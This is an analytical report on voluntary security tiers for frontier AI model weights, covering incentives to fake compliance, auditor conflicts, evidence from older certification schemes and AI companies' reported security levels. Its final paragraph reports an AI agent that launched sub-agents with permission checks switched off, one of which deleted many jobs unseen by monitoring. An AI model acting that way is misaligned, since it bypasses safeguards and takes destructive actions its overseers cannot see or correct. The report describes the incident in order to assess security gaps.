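Real compliance earns the company *R* − *C*, or 40. Paper compliance earns it *R* − *F* − *pL* on average, or 90 − 200*p*. Paper compliance therefore earns more whenever *F* + *pL* is less than *C*, which in this example means whenever the chance of exposure, *p*, is below 25%. At a 10% chance of exposure, paper compliance earns an average of 70, compared with 40 for real compliance. At a 40% chance, it earns an average of 10.

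The reward appears in both sums, so a larger one can persuade a company to join but doesn't affect whether it complies honestly or fakes. If *R* rises to 300, the company earns 200 more either way, and the break-even chance is still 25%. When *p* is 10%, faking costs an average of 30, so any reward above 30 attracts companies that fake. When *p* is 40%, faking costs an average of 90, and companies join honestly once the reward exceeds 60.

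The result changes if a company caught faking also loses the reward. Faking then pays more only when *F* + *p*(*L* + *R*) is less than *C*, so a larger reward gives the company more to lose. Ball's proposed safe harbour works this way because a developer that breaks the standards can lose its protection from lawsuits. A reward the company has already spent, such as the profit on a finished contract, is harder to take back.

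Real security also benefits the company itself. Spence similarly notes that education may bring returns besides a higher wage. If the company's benefit is *B*, real compliance earns *R* + *B* − *C*, and faking earns more only when *F* + *pL* is less than *C* − *B*.

| Change to the example | Faking pays more if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The reward rises to 300 | 25% |
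| Exposure also forfeits the reward of 100 | 17% |
| Exposure also forfeits a reward of 300 | 10% |
| Real security is worth 20 to the company | 15% |
| Real security is worth 50 to the company | Faking never pays more |

If the company's own benefit exceeds the full cost of 60, it will improve its security even without a badge. SL1 and much of SL2 are probably close to this case.

A scheme for SL4 or SL5 needs much stronger checks or penalties than one for SL2. Suppose real compliance at one of these higher tiers costs a company 400 and is worth 60 to it, for a net cost of 340. Faking compliance costs at most 210, even if exposure is certain. If the company keeps the reward after exposure, no reward is large enough to make real compliance the better choice.

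California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would make little difference at these amounts, so most of *L* would have to come from lost customers, cancelled contracts or lawsuits.

The model treats compliance as all or nothing and assumes that managers know which they have chosen. It also leaves out the many managers who would refuse to lie even if lying would benefit the company. A company can end up complying only on paper without anyone deciding to deceive, and the same weak checks would let it keep its tier.

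### Why exposure is unlikely

In Spence's signaling model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them, and they adjust the wages they offer for education if it proves a poor guide. Someone who relies on a security tier rarely gets this feedback, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a theft has occurred.

A state that has copied a model's weights has good reason to hide it. If the company found out, it would close the route the state used, which the state may want to use again for the next model. Discovery might also lead to sanctions or retaliation.

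Suppose a company with fake controls has a 20% chance each year of losing its weights, a 20% chance that such a theft becomes public, and a 50% chance that outsiders then connect it to the false claim. The chance of exposure this way is 2% a year, or about 10% over five years. In the example above, the chance of exposure would have to reach 25% before the company would do as well by being honest as by faking its controls.

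Outsiders also can't inspect most controls. The Financial Times' ratings, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, came from two people familiar with the matter, according to ProtoThema. Daily Sabah adds that Reuters could not verify the report. If an international news agency can't confirm a company's level, a hospital choosing an AI supplier probably can't either. newmoney's *Financial Times* notes that the ratings assess how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

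The same episode is evidence that the state of a company's security can become public without a theft, because people who know about it talk. An elaborate deception needs many employees to stay silent, and any of them could go to a journalist or a regulator. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore raise *p* more than waiting for a theft to be discovered.

Being caught in a false claim could also do more harm to an AI company than to one of Spence's job applicants. Spence assumes that applicants are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Leading AI companies are few and deal with the same customers and governments for years, so they have more to lose from one false claim, but only if someone discovers that it was false.

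### Policies that stay on paper

Decoupling means adopting a standard on paper without changing daily practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt rules because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the rules help with the work. These general rules then conflict with particular cases. An organisation that enforced them strictly would keep documenting its own failures, so it's tempted to keep the rules but avoid checking compliance closely.

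Suppose a company requires two people to approve any access to its weights. A server fails at three in the morning, and the only engineer awake can't repair it without a second approval. After a few nights like this, colleagues start approving each other's requests without reading them. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, and the written policy is still in force.

Meyer and Rowan noticed that decoupled organisations count activities and neglect results. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates. An AI company might similarly publish how many employees completed its security training, but not how long its staff took to notice the testers in its last simulated attack. If a company's approval records show that approvers accepted all 5,000 requests in a year, most of them within seconds, the approvers probably weren't reading them.

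External checks may not correct this. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies and boards often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because inspection could damage the confidence everyone relies on. Their article presents a theory, with examples mostly from schools, hospitals and public services, so it gives a reason to look for decoupling at AI companies but doesn't estimate how common it is there.

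### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, which gives it a reason to look less hard or describe a failure mildly. The client doesn't have to ask for this, because it can hire someone else next year.

The American start-up Delve, which sells software that helps companies comply with standards such as SOC 2, has been accused of an extreme version of this problem. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused it of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without checking (*Delve*, 2026). DeepDelver also cited a leaked spreadsheet of several hundred draft reports. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the text was allegedly identical in 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports, down to the grammatical errors.

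Delve denies issuing reports, saying that independent auditors do. It says it gives customers templates, not ready-made evidence. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the company blamed an attacker, who it said had stolen and misrepresented its data. Its chief executive still said Delve had fallen short of its own standard, and offered customers free new audits. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has parted ways with Delve.

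The allegations are unproven, but they suggest that outsiders can look for signs of a poor audit by comparing reports on different companies. Some identical wording is normal, since auditors apply the same standard. Identical test results or system descriptions would be much harder to explain if the companies' systems differ. It would also be suspicious if an auditor had never failed a client, or if a company replaced its auditor soon after a critical report.

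Software that writes convincing documents also makes paper compliance cheaper. If *F* falls from 10 to 2 in the original example, faking pays more than complying as long as the chance of exposure is below 29%, up from 25%. The change is small because most of the cost of faking comes from the risk of being caught, so better checks matter more than harder paperwork.

### Controls that are easy to document

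A company deciding which security controls to adopt first may prefer those that produce clear evidence. For example, it can use a spreadsheet to prove that every employee has taken a security course. Searching for stray copies of the weights is more useful, but any copies it finds are awkward evidence, and it can never be sure it has found them all.

The result can be a gap between means and ends, even at a company that does everything its policies require. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish this from the gap between policy and practice, and argue that the means-ends gap has become more common and consequential. They expect it where people can't easily tell whether an activity achieves its purpose. Organisations then develop more complicated structures, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals.

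A tier meant to protect against leading states can easily signal security without adding it, because nobody can readily measure how much a given control reduces the chance of theft. If two engineers each spend half the year collecting evidence for auditors, the company loses a year of one engineer's work on its defences.

The order in which a company completes its controls gives some indication of whether it is adding security or only signaling it. A company may finish its written policies and training courses in the first year, while its hardware egress limit is still "planned" in the third. The delay may be innocent, since hardware takes longer to build. To check, an outsider can ask whether the company has ordered the equipment, assigned staff to install it and set a date.

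### Stopping at the cut-off

In Spence's model, once an employer sets an education cut-off, workers choose either no education or exactly the amount required, because any other amount costs them extra money without raising their pay. A tiered standard gives companies the same incentive to cluster at the minimum a tier requires.

Suppose SL3 costs a company 60 and earns it a reward of 100, while SL4 costs 200 and earns 130. The company will stop at SL3, even if spending 5 more on a few improvements would block many more attacks. A company already well above SL3's requirements might even save money by reducing its security to meet only those requirements.

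A company that barely clears a tier's cut-off has still met the standard, so a cluster of companies just above it isn't fraud. The tier is misleading when a company meets the wording in a way that adds little protection, or when an assessor rounds up a near miss. If hundreds of companies were rated, an unusual number of scores just above the cut-off and very few just below it would be a warning sign. There are too few frontier developers to use this test, and two companies reportedly near SL3 are not enough to show a pattern.

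Looking inside a single company is more practical. RAND's SL1 normally allows two weeks for installing software updates. If nearly every update goes in on the thirteenth or fourteenth day, staff are probably scheduling updates by the deadline rather than by risk, since urgent fixes should go in much sooner than routine ones.

A company benefits from its own security, so some improvements are worth buying even without a reward. This works against bunching. A standard could also reward progress between tiers, but it would lose some of the simplicity that makes tiers useful to customers.

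### Changing what the level means

A company that can't meet a level may be able to redefine the level and keep its name. Meyer and Rowan describe a slow version of this in American schools. The schools used to provide specific training that outsiders could judge strictly. Later they offered a vaguer service, which people judged by certificates and outsiders had less power to inspect.

AI companies can change a level's definition faster when they write the levels themselves, as Anthropic did when it excluded more insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers days before activating it. A company can also keep the definition but avoid admitting that the level applies. GovAI reports that Anthropic saw this danger in its old policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

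A dated changelog, such as the one Anthropic publishes, makes it easier to notice when a company has redefined a level. A reader can compare the old and new texts and ask whether the company would have met the old one. A change deserves more suspicion if it makes the level easier to meet, comes shortly before a deadline and keeps the same name. It may still be a sensible correction, because early definitions are often wrong. Including the version in every claim, as in "ASL-3, May 2025 text", would at least stop customers from assuming the label still means what it used to.

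### What an imperfect tier can still do

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They thought people who publicly commit to a rule also commit to making things work behind the scenes. Such displays of good faith are "in no way fraudulent", they wrote, and may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. According to the doc.surf encyclopedia entry on decoupling, policies and practices that start out separate "may eventually become coupled".

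A public commitment to a security tier could lead an AI company to budget more for security. A head of security who asks for $20 million has a stronger case if the company has promised a level it doesn't yet meet. Anthropic hoped its policy would act as "an internal forcing function", and its 2026 policy lists this as a past success. That is the company's own assessment, and outsiders can't tell what it would have spent without the policy.

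Tiers also give critics and companies a shared vocabulary. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal. Because she named a level, the companies can answer by showing which of its measures they have instead of just saying that they take security seriously. Rosen is research director at IAPS, which supports stronger standards, but others can check her claim against the scale without relying on her judgement.

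A written commitment is also a record that people can use later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments and examines how far it broke promises. This criticism depends on Anthropic having published the commitments.

In the original example, a record that raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% would make honesty the better choice. The standard might add no security in its first year but still have this effect later, once employees, auditors or courts could compare a precise claim with the facts.

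People disagree about how binding the commitment should be. thezvi reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy, now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic says its new goals are "not hard commitments", though it will grade its progress openly. A company has less reason to hide a missed goal than a broken promise, so its reports may be more honest, but it also has less reason to spend heavily on meeting the goal because it loses less by missing it.

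An imperfect tier can do harm if people treat it as a guarantee. A government might stop questioning a company because it has a rating, or a customer might choose that company over an unrated rival with better security. The reward for claiming a tier should therefore depend on how well someone has checked the claim. An insurer could give a small discount for a self-assessed SL3 and the full discount only after a realistic attack exercise, with a contract that lets it recover the discount if the claim is false.

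## What older voluntary and tiered schemes achieved

Companies have long used voluntary badges to vouch for their privacy practices, pollution control and computer security. Some of these schemes are large and old enough for researchers to measure what they achieved. Websites that displayed one seal were less trustworthy than those without it. A reform of factory audits in India reduced pollution.

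### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites. Sites paid it to review how they handled personal data, and those that passed could display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) examined whether the seal helped visitors avoid bad sites.

Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe with other sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified ones untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, according to his summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

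Edelman (2006) blames lax checks. A dubious site gains a lot from a seal, while a famous shop gains little because people already trust it. In Spence's signalling model, a signal must be harder for weak candidates to obtain, so the seal fails if the dubious site can pass as easily as the shop. Edelman also pointed out that certifiers were paid for each certificate they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

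TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every site it certified had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a 12% failure rate doesn't show whether TRUSTe rejected the dangerous applicants or only the ones with badly written privacy policies. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission said TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

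The study has limits. SiteAdvisor didn't measure quite what TRUSTe certified, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still offer harmful software. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. And the study compared sites at only one time, so it can't show whether earning a seal changed their behavior. Still, in an earlier version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value. This supports his view that a seal's value depends on how strictly applicants are checked.

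### A chemical industry pledge without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members pledged to follow shared codes on pollution and safety. Until 2002, the programme required no independent certification, and it had no penalties for members that performed badly.

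King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary pledge, made its members cleaner. Members did reduce their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the study covered 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products.

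King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, and that companies that benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work can defeat even a powerful industry body. Critics had expected this opportunism, while supporters of self-regulation had expected members to put pressure on one another to improve.

Members' slower progress is evidence that the codes did not strongly improve behaviour, since members should not otherwise have fallen behind companies that had never signed them. It doesn't prove that joining made a company worse. Companies chose whether to belong to the association, and those with a pollution problem may have had more reason to seek its good reputation.

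### ISO 14001 and the plants that join

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A certified plant must set goals, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct problems, but the standard doesn't limit its emissions. Outside auditors check the management system before certification and return regularly, but the plant pays them and their findings usually stay private.

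In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the scheme had weak monitoring and sanctions (the "weak swords" of the title). *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, found that joining the scheme also improved compliance with government regulations.

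The main difficulty in measuring what these schemes achieved is that better-run plants may be more likely to join. Suppose 100 careful plants cut emissions by 10% a year and 100 careless ones by 2%, and that a certificate changes nothing. If 80 of the careful plants and 20 of the careless ones join, members will cut emissions by an average of 8.4% a year and non-members by 3.6%, so the certificate will look effective even though it had no effect.

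Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and used statistical methods to allow for the possibility that performance influenced the decision to join, and the difference persisted. These methods make the result more credible but can't fully account for unrecorded factors, such as a new manager who cares about pollution and also wants the certificate. Other studies of ISO 14001 have found mixed results, and plants with the same certificate differ greatly in how thoroughly they apply the standard.

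Regular outside audits are the most obvious difference between ISO 14001 and the early Responsible Care programme. However, every facility in the 2005 study was also subject to pollution law. The standard may have helped managers meet obligations that inspectors could enforce, which is easier than persuading them to do something the law doesn't require.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment, which largely avoids bias from which firms choose to join. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that randomly assigned 473 plants either to keep this system or to follow new rules.

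The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors were not measuring honestly.

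Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between a plant's pollution and the average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements. The regulator could also punish the factories, and honest reports might have changed their behaviour less if it couldn't. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator was on the study team from the start and approved the reforms under test. An industry that disliked the idea could have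 refused such an experiment.

The trial is still strong evidence that the usual arrangement, in which a company picks and pays its own auditor, can produce almost worthless reports. It also shows that changing the auditor's incentives can improve how the company behaves, even when the standard stays the same.

### Cyber Essentials and the missing insurance claims

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against the most common internet attacks. It covers five basics: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. At the lower level, an organisation answers a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems. Both certificates last one year.

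Cyber Essentials certification has grown steadily. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* reports that assessors issued fewer than 500 certificates in January 2017 and almost 3,500 in January 2023. But The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million that could.

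UK ministers cite insurance data as evidence that Cyber Essentials works. A speech the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* based that conclusion on certified organisations being 92% less likely to make a claim. An earlier official figure was 80%. If certification caused the whole 92% difference, 1,000 organisations that would normally make 25 claims would make two.

Some of the difference probably has other causes. An organisation that applies for a certificate may already have a competent IT department, or be in a trade that criminals rarely attack. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) mentions that many providers include insurance with the certificate, often free. The data could therefore include many small organisations that wouldn't otherwise have bought a policy and might not think of claiming on it. A fair comparison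 would match certified and uncertified organisations by size, trade and type of policy.

A 2026 UK government press release said that organisations with Cyber Essentials had made "92% fewer insurance claims" and that this proved the scheme worked. The figure is evidence about security only if it compares how likely certified and uncertified organisations were to claim. A comparison of total claims would prove nothing, because certified organisations are so few that they would make about 99% fewer claims in total even if each was just as likely to claim as any other organisation.

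The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Among the certified organisations in its survey, 69% thought they had become more competitive, and 80% agreed that certification could reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. Both figures reflect the opinions of organisations that had already chosen to pay for certification.

Still, the scheme plausibly prevents attacks, because criminals who scan the internet for old software will find less of it at a certified firm. Insurers could provide a better test by publishing separate claim rates for the basic and Plus certificates. If Plus holders made fewer claims than similar organisations with only the basic certificate, that would suggest the hands-on test was worth its cost.

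### American defence contractors mark their own work

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, and many hold sensitive information that isn't classified. Since 2016, federal rules have required contractors to apply 15 basic security controls to ordinary contract information, and the department has required 110 controls for more sensitive material. For years, the department mostly relied on companies to report their own compliance.

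In 2019, the US Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors didn't consistently implement the required security controls. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), described in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. CMMC has three levels, and both the controls and the checks become stricter as the information becomes more sensitive.

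| CMMC level | Information it protects | Controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the company itself if the information isn't defence-related |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

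CMMC is voluntary only for companies that can do without defence contracts. It is still a useful precedent because its single scale covers both the strength of security controls and the assurance that they are in place, and because court cases have shown how inaccurate some companies' self-assessed scores were.

Contractors score themselves against the 110 controls. A perfect score is 110, and a contractor loses one, three or five points for each missing control, so the lowest possible score is −203. One contractor, MORSE Corp, claimed 104 when its actual score was −142, according to *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), an article by DTC, which sells compliance services. MORSE had lost about four-fifths of the points it could lose. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

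In November 2026, ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they lacked required security controls and submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government didn't identify any attack or data breach. The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly bill the government while breaking the terms of a contract, so prosecutors can punish a false security claim even if nothing has been stolen. A whistleblower who brings a successful case receives part of the money.

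These two cases can't show how common false scores are, since investigators don't pick companies at random. But doubts about the scores are widespread, even among contractors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Outside assessments appear to find real gaps. In an industry survey that MeriTalk reported, 63% of contractors that had faced one said they passed at the first attempt. More than a third therefore probably had something left to fix, even though nearly all the assessed contractors had paid advisers to help them prepare.

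The department had planned that, from 10 November 2026, contracts involving sensitive defence information would generally require outside assessments, but it suspended the plan on 13 July. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), contractors must still implement the 110 controls, report their own scores and confirm each year that they comply.

The department gave cost as one reason. Its own estimates for an assessment had ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, but preparation can cost more than the assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. He said the answer was "not to lower the bar" and wanted the government to label sensitive information more precisely so that fewer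 companies would need assessments.

Another reason was a shortage of assessors. In March, GAO had criticised the department for not documenting how it would cope if there were too few. In July, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026).

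Contractors and others sent the department more than 1,100 responses about reform, and over half supported the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that Davies said CMMC should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in keeping them employed, replied that self-assessment had already been tried and failed. In October, the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force at the congressional hearing on 18 November.

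*DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that 78% of surveyed companies said they were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments. Larger contractors can demand certification from their suppliers whatever the government does, and only 23% of larger contractors said they were relaxing their requirements.

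CMMC has so far provided good evidence that self-assessment is unreliable, but very little evidence about whether outside assessment prevents theft. The Defense Department suspended the requirement before it could produce that evidence.

### Hundreds of SOC 2 reports with no incidents

Outside audits can also fail, as the allegations against the compliance start-up Delve illustrate. The leaked SOC 2 reports looked suspicious because their wording was nearly identical and because, according to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, all 259 Type 2 reports stated that the audited company had had no security incidents during the period covered.

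Cyber Matters considers it close to impossible that all 259 companies had no incidents during the period, but the likelihood depends on how common incidents are. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident, the chance that none had one would be about 1 in 600,000. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 7%. Many of Delve's customers were young companies, and some may have had few incidents or failed to notice them. The identical text is stronger evidence, although Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

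If the allegations against Delve are true, the companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones that face lawsuits and regulators, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A start-up might have bought a SOC 2 report in good faith, shown it to a hospital and promised in the contract that its controls worked. Neither could easily have discovered the problem, because each saw only one report.

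### Features and results

The table compares the schemes by what applicants had to pass, who checked them later, what happened to members that broke the rules, and whether outsiders could see the results.

| Scheme | Entry check | Independent audit | Sanction | Public outcome data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seals | Lax, according to Edelman | None beyond the paid certifier | Loss of the seal | None | Certified sites were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
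| Responsible Care before 2002 | A pledge | None | None | Emissions, reported by law | Members improved more slowly |
| ISO 14001 | Audit of the management system | Yes, paid by the plant | Loss of the certificate | Emissions, reported by law | Members reduced emissions more |
| Gujarat's old audits | None, as audits were compulsory | Yes, chosen and paid by the plant | Action by the regulator | None | Most violations went unreported |
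| Gujarat's reformed audits | None, as audits were compulsory | Yes, assigned at random, paid centrally and rechecked | Action by the regulator, and lower pay for inaccurate auditors | None | False reports fell by about 80%, and pollution fell |
| Cyber Essentials | Reviewed questionnaire | Technical test at the higher level only | Loss of the certificate | Overall claim figures | 92% lower likelihood of a claim, partly due to who joins |
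| CMMC self-assessment | The company's own score | None | Lawsuits over false claims | None | Some scores were badly inflated |
| SOC 2 | Auditor's report | Yes, chosen and paid by the company | Professional discipline for auditors | None | Allegedly copied reports in one large case |

Independent audits appear in both successful and unsuccessful schemes. The schemes differ more in whether the auditor had a reason to report truthfully and whether anyone could catch a false report. The table can't isolate the effect of any one feature because it covers few schemes, all in different industries. The Gujarat trial is the exception, because the plants, pollution limits and regulator were the same in both groups.

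### What carries over to frontier AI

The evidence on auditors' incentives applies most directly to AI. An auditor of an AI company faces the same temptation to report favorably on its clients as one in Gujarat, and perhaps a stronger one. If only four developers need the service, losing one client could cost an auditor a quarter of its business. Anthropic plans to pay Accenture directly for evaluations, as companies paid their auditors under the old Gujarat system. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could choose the auditor.

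Rechecking also works for many security controls. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, such as whether an account needs a physical security key. If the auditor had invented ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the second team rechecked at least one of them. But this tests only whether the first auditor was honest and careful. If both teams lack the skills of a leading state's hackers, they will miss the same weakness and their results will still agree.

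Assigning auditors at random is harder when few are qualified. If there were only two, a company would get the same one about half the time, and either might be preparing a bid for other work from that company. The shortage of CMMC assessors suggests that a scheme should train and vet its auditors before it makes their approval a condition of anything valuable. The cost objection to CMMC matters much less for frontier developers, because a $200,000 bill that can drive a five-person workshop out of defence work would be negligible for them.

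Edelman's result may not apply directly to AI developers. TRUSTe could attract the worst of hundreds of thousands of little-known websites, whereas the leading AI developers are well known, and journalists and governments watch them individually. Responsible Care is a closer comparison. One bad accident could ruin the reputation that chemical companies shared, but they didn't put enough pressure on one another to make the pledge work. AI companies would also suffer from a rival's disaster, but as in the chemical industry, that shared interest is unlikely to make a voluntary standard work without sanctions.

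The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials apply least to frontier AI. The scheme concentrates on common attacks, and a criminal who finds one firm's software up to date can try another firm. A state that wants a particular frontier model has only one company to steal it from and can keep trying for years. The scheme's five basic controls would be a small part of what it had to overcome.

Researchers will also struggle to repeat these studies for AI. King and Lenox, like Potoski and Prakash, could compare companies because US law required plants to report their emissions publicly. No similar register exists for stolen weights, and there are very few companies to compare. With a tier that cut each developer's annual chance of losing its weights from 20% to 10%, five developers would have a 59% chance of a year without a theft if all of them adopted it, and a 33% chance if none did. A year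 without thefts would therefore be weak evidence that the tier worked, even if companies discovered and reported every theft.

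## What AI companies have achieved so far

Most public evidence about AI companies' security levels comes from one newspaper report and from Anthropic's descriptions of its own defences. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic's publications are broadly consistent with that rating, and suggest that Anthropic is just below SL3 rather than at it.

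### The December 2026 ratings

The newspaper relied on the assessments and two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report. Daily Sabah, The Free Press Journal (2026) and Protothema all relay the report without identifying the assessors, the assessment date or the systems covered. Their readers can't tell whether the assessors tried to break in or only compared documents with RAND's lists.

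In their reported statements, the companies neither confirmed nor disputed the ratings. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

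Brianna Rosen is more critical and thinks both companies fall short of SL3, though low ratings also support her institute, IAPS, in its case for a data-centre security standard. According to The Free Press Journal, she thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access. RAND requires a completely isolated network only at SL5, so her advice is aimed at stopping attacks by states, which takes much more than completing SL3.

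If the ratings are right, both companies have probably improved since May 2024, when RAND found that frontier companies had not comprehensively implemented any of its eight urgent measures. Several of those measures, such as central storage of the weights and insider-threat programmes, belong to SL3. But RAND thought companies could complete most of the eight within about a year, and after two and a half years these two had apparently either only just reached SL3 or were still short of it.

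### Ten controls and the people they may not stop

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten "notable" controls that protect its weights. A criminal who tricks an engineer into revealing a password still can't log in without a hardware security key and a device that Anthropic manages. The criminal could instead steal the digital token that keeps the engineer logged in, but Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, and the most privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Malware on the engineer's laptop should fail too, because the laptop runs only approved software. If the criminal still gets through, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing traffic slow down copying.

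A dishonest engineer would already have the key, the laptop and the right network location, so the main obstacles left would be the second approval, the traffic limits and the monitoring.

Anthropic says its protections are not designed to stop such people, or states that use new methods of attack. It wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission is more credible than a boast would be, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. It is also relevant to the December ratings, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders.

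Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) provides further evidence by listing projects the company considered in February 2026. The table compares some of RAND's measures with what Anthropic has published about its own.

| RAND's measure | Level | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys | SL2 | In use |
| Egress limit | SL3 | In use on the network, with no published speed |
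| Staff can use the weights only through software that hinders copying | SL3 | A pilot was one of several candidate projects in February 2026 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | SL3 | Planned in October 2024, but insiders with access remain outside the standard |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | A study of using it throughout research and development was another candidate |

The third row is the strongest sign of a gap at SL3. Anthropic considered testing a system in which all staff, including researchers, would use its models through an API rather than work with the raw weights. This suggests that not all staff already worked that way. In April it chose two other projects instead.

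The August risk report lists the same ten controls as February's, according to rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six; in February it marked only one redaction in the list. The defences may have weakened, or Anthropic may have become more thorough about recording their limits. Outsiders cannot measure progress over those six months from the list alone.

One incident in the August report shows how much a list of controls can leave out. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring of AI use covered neither the employee nor the agents, so staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. If an agent had copied a file instead, no missing jobs would have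 alerted staff, although other security systems might have caught it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but rud.is reports that the monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

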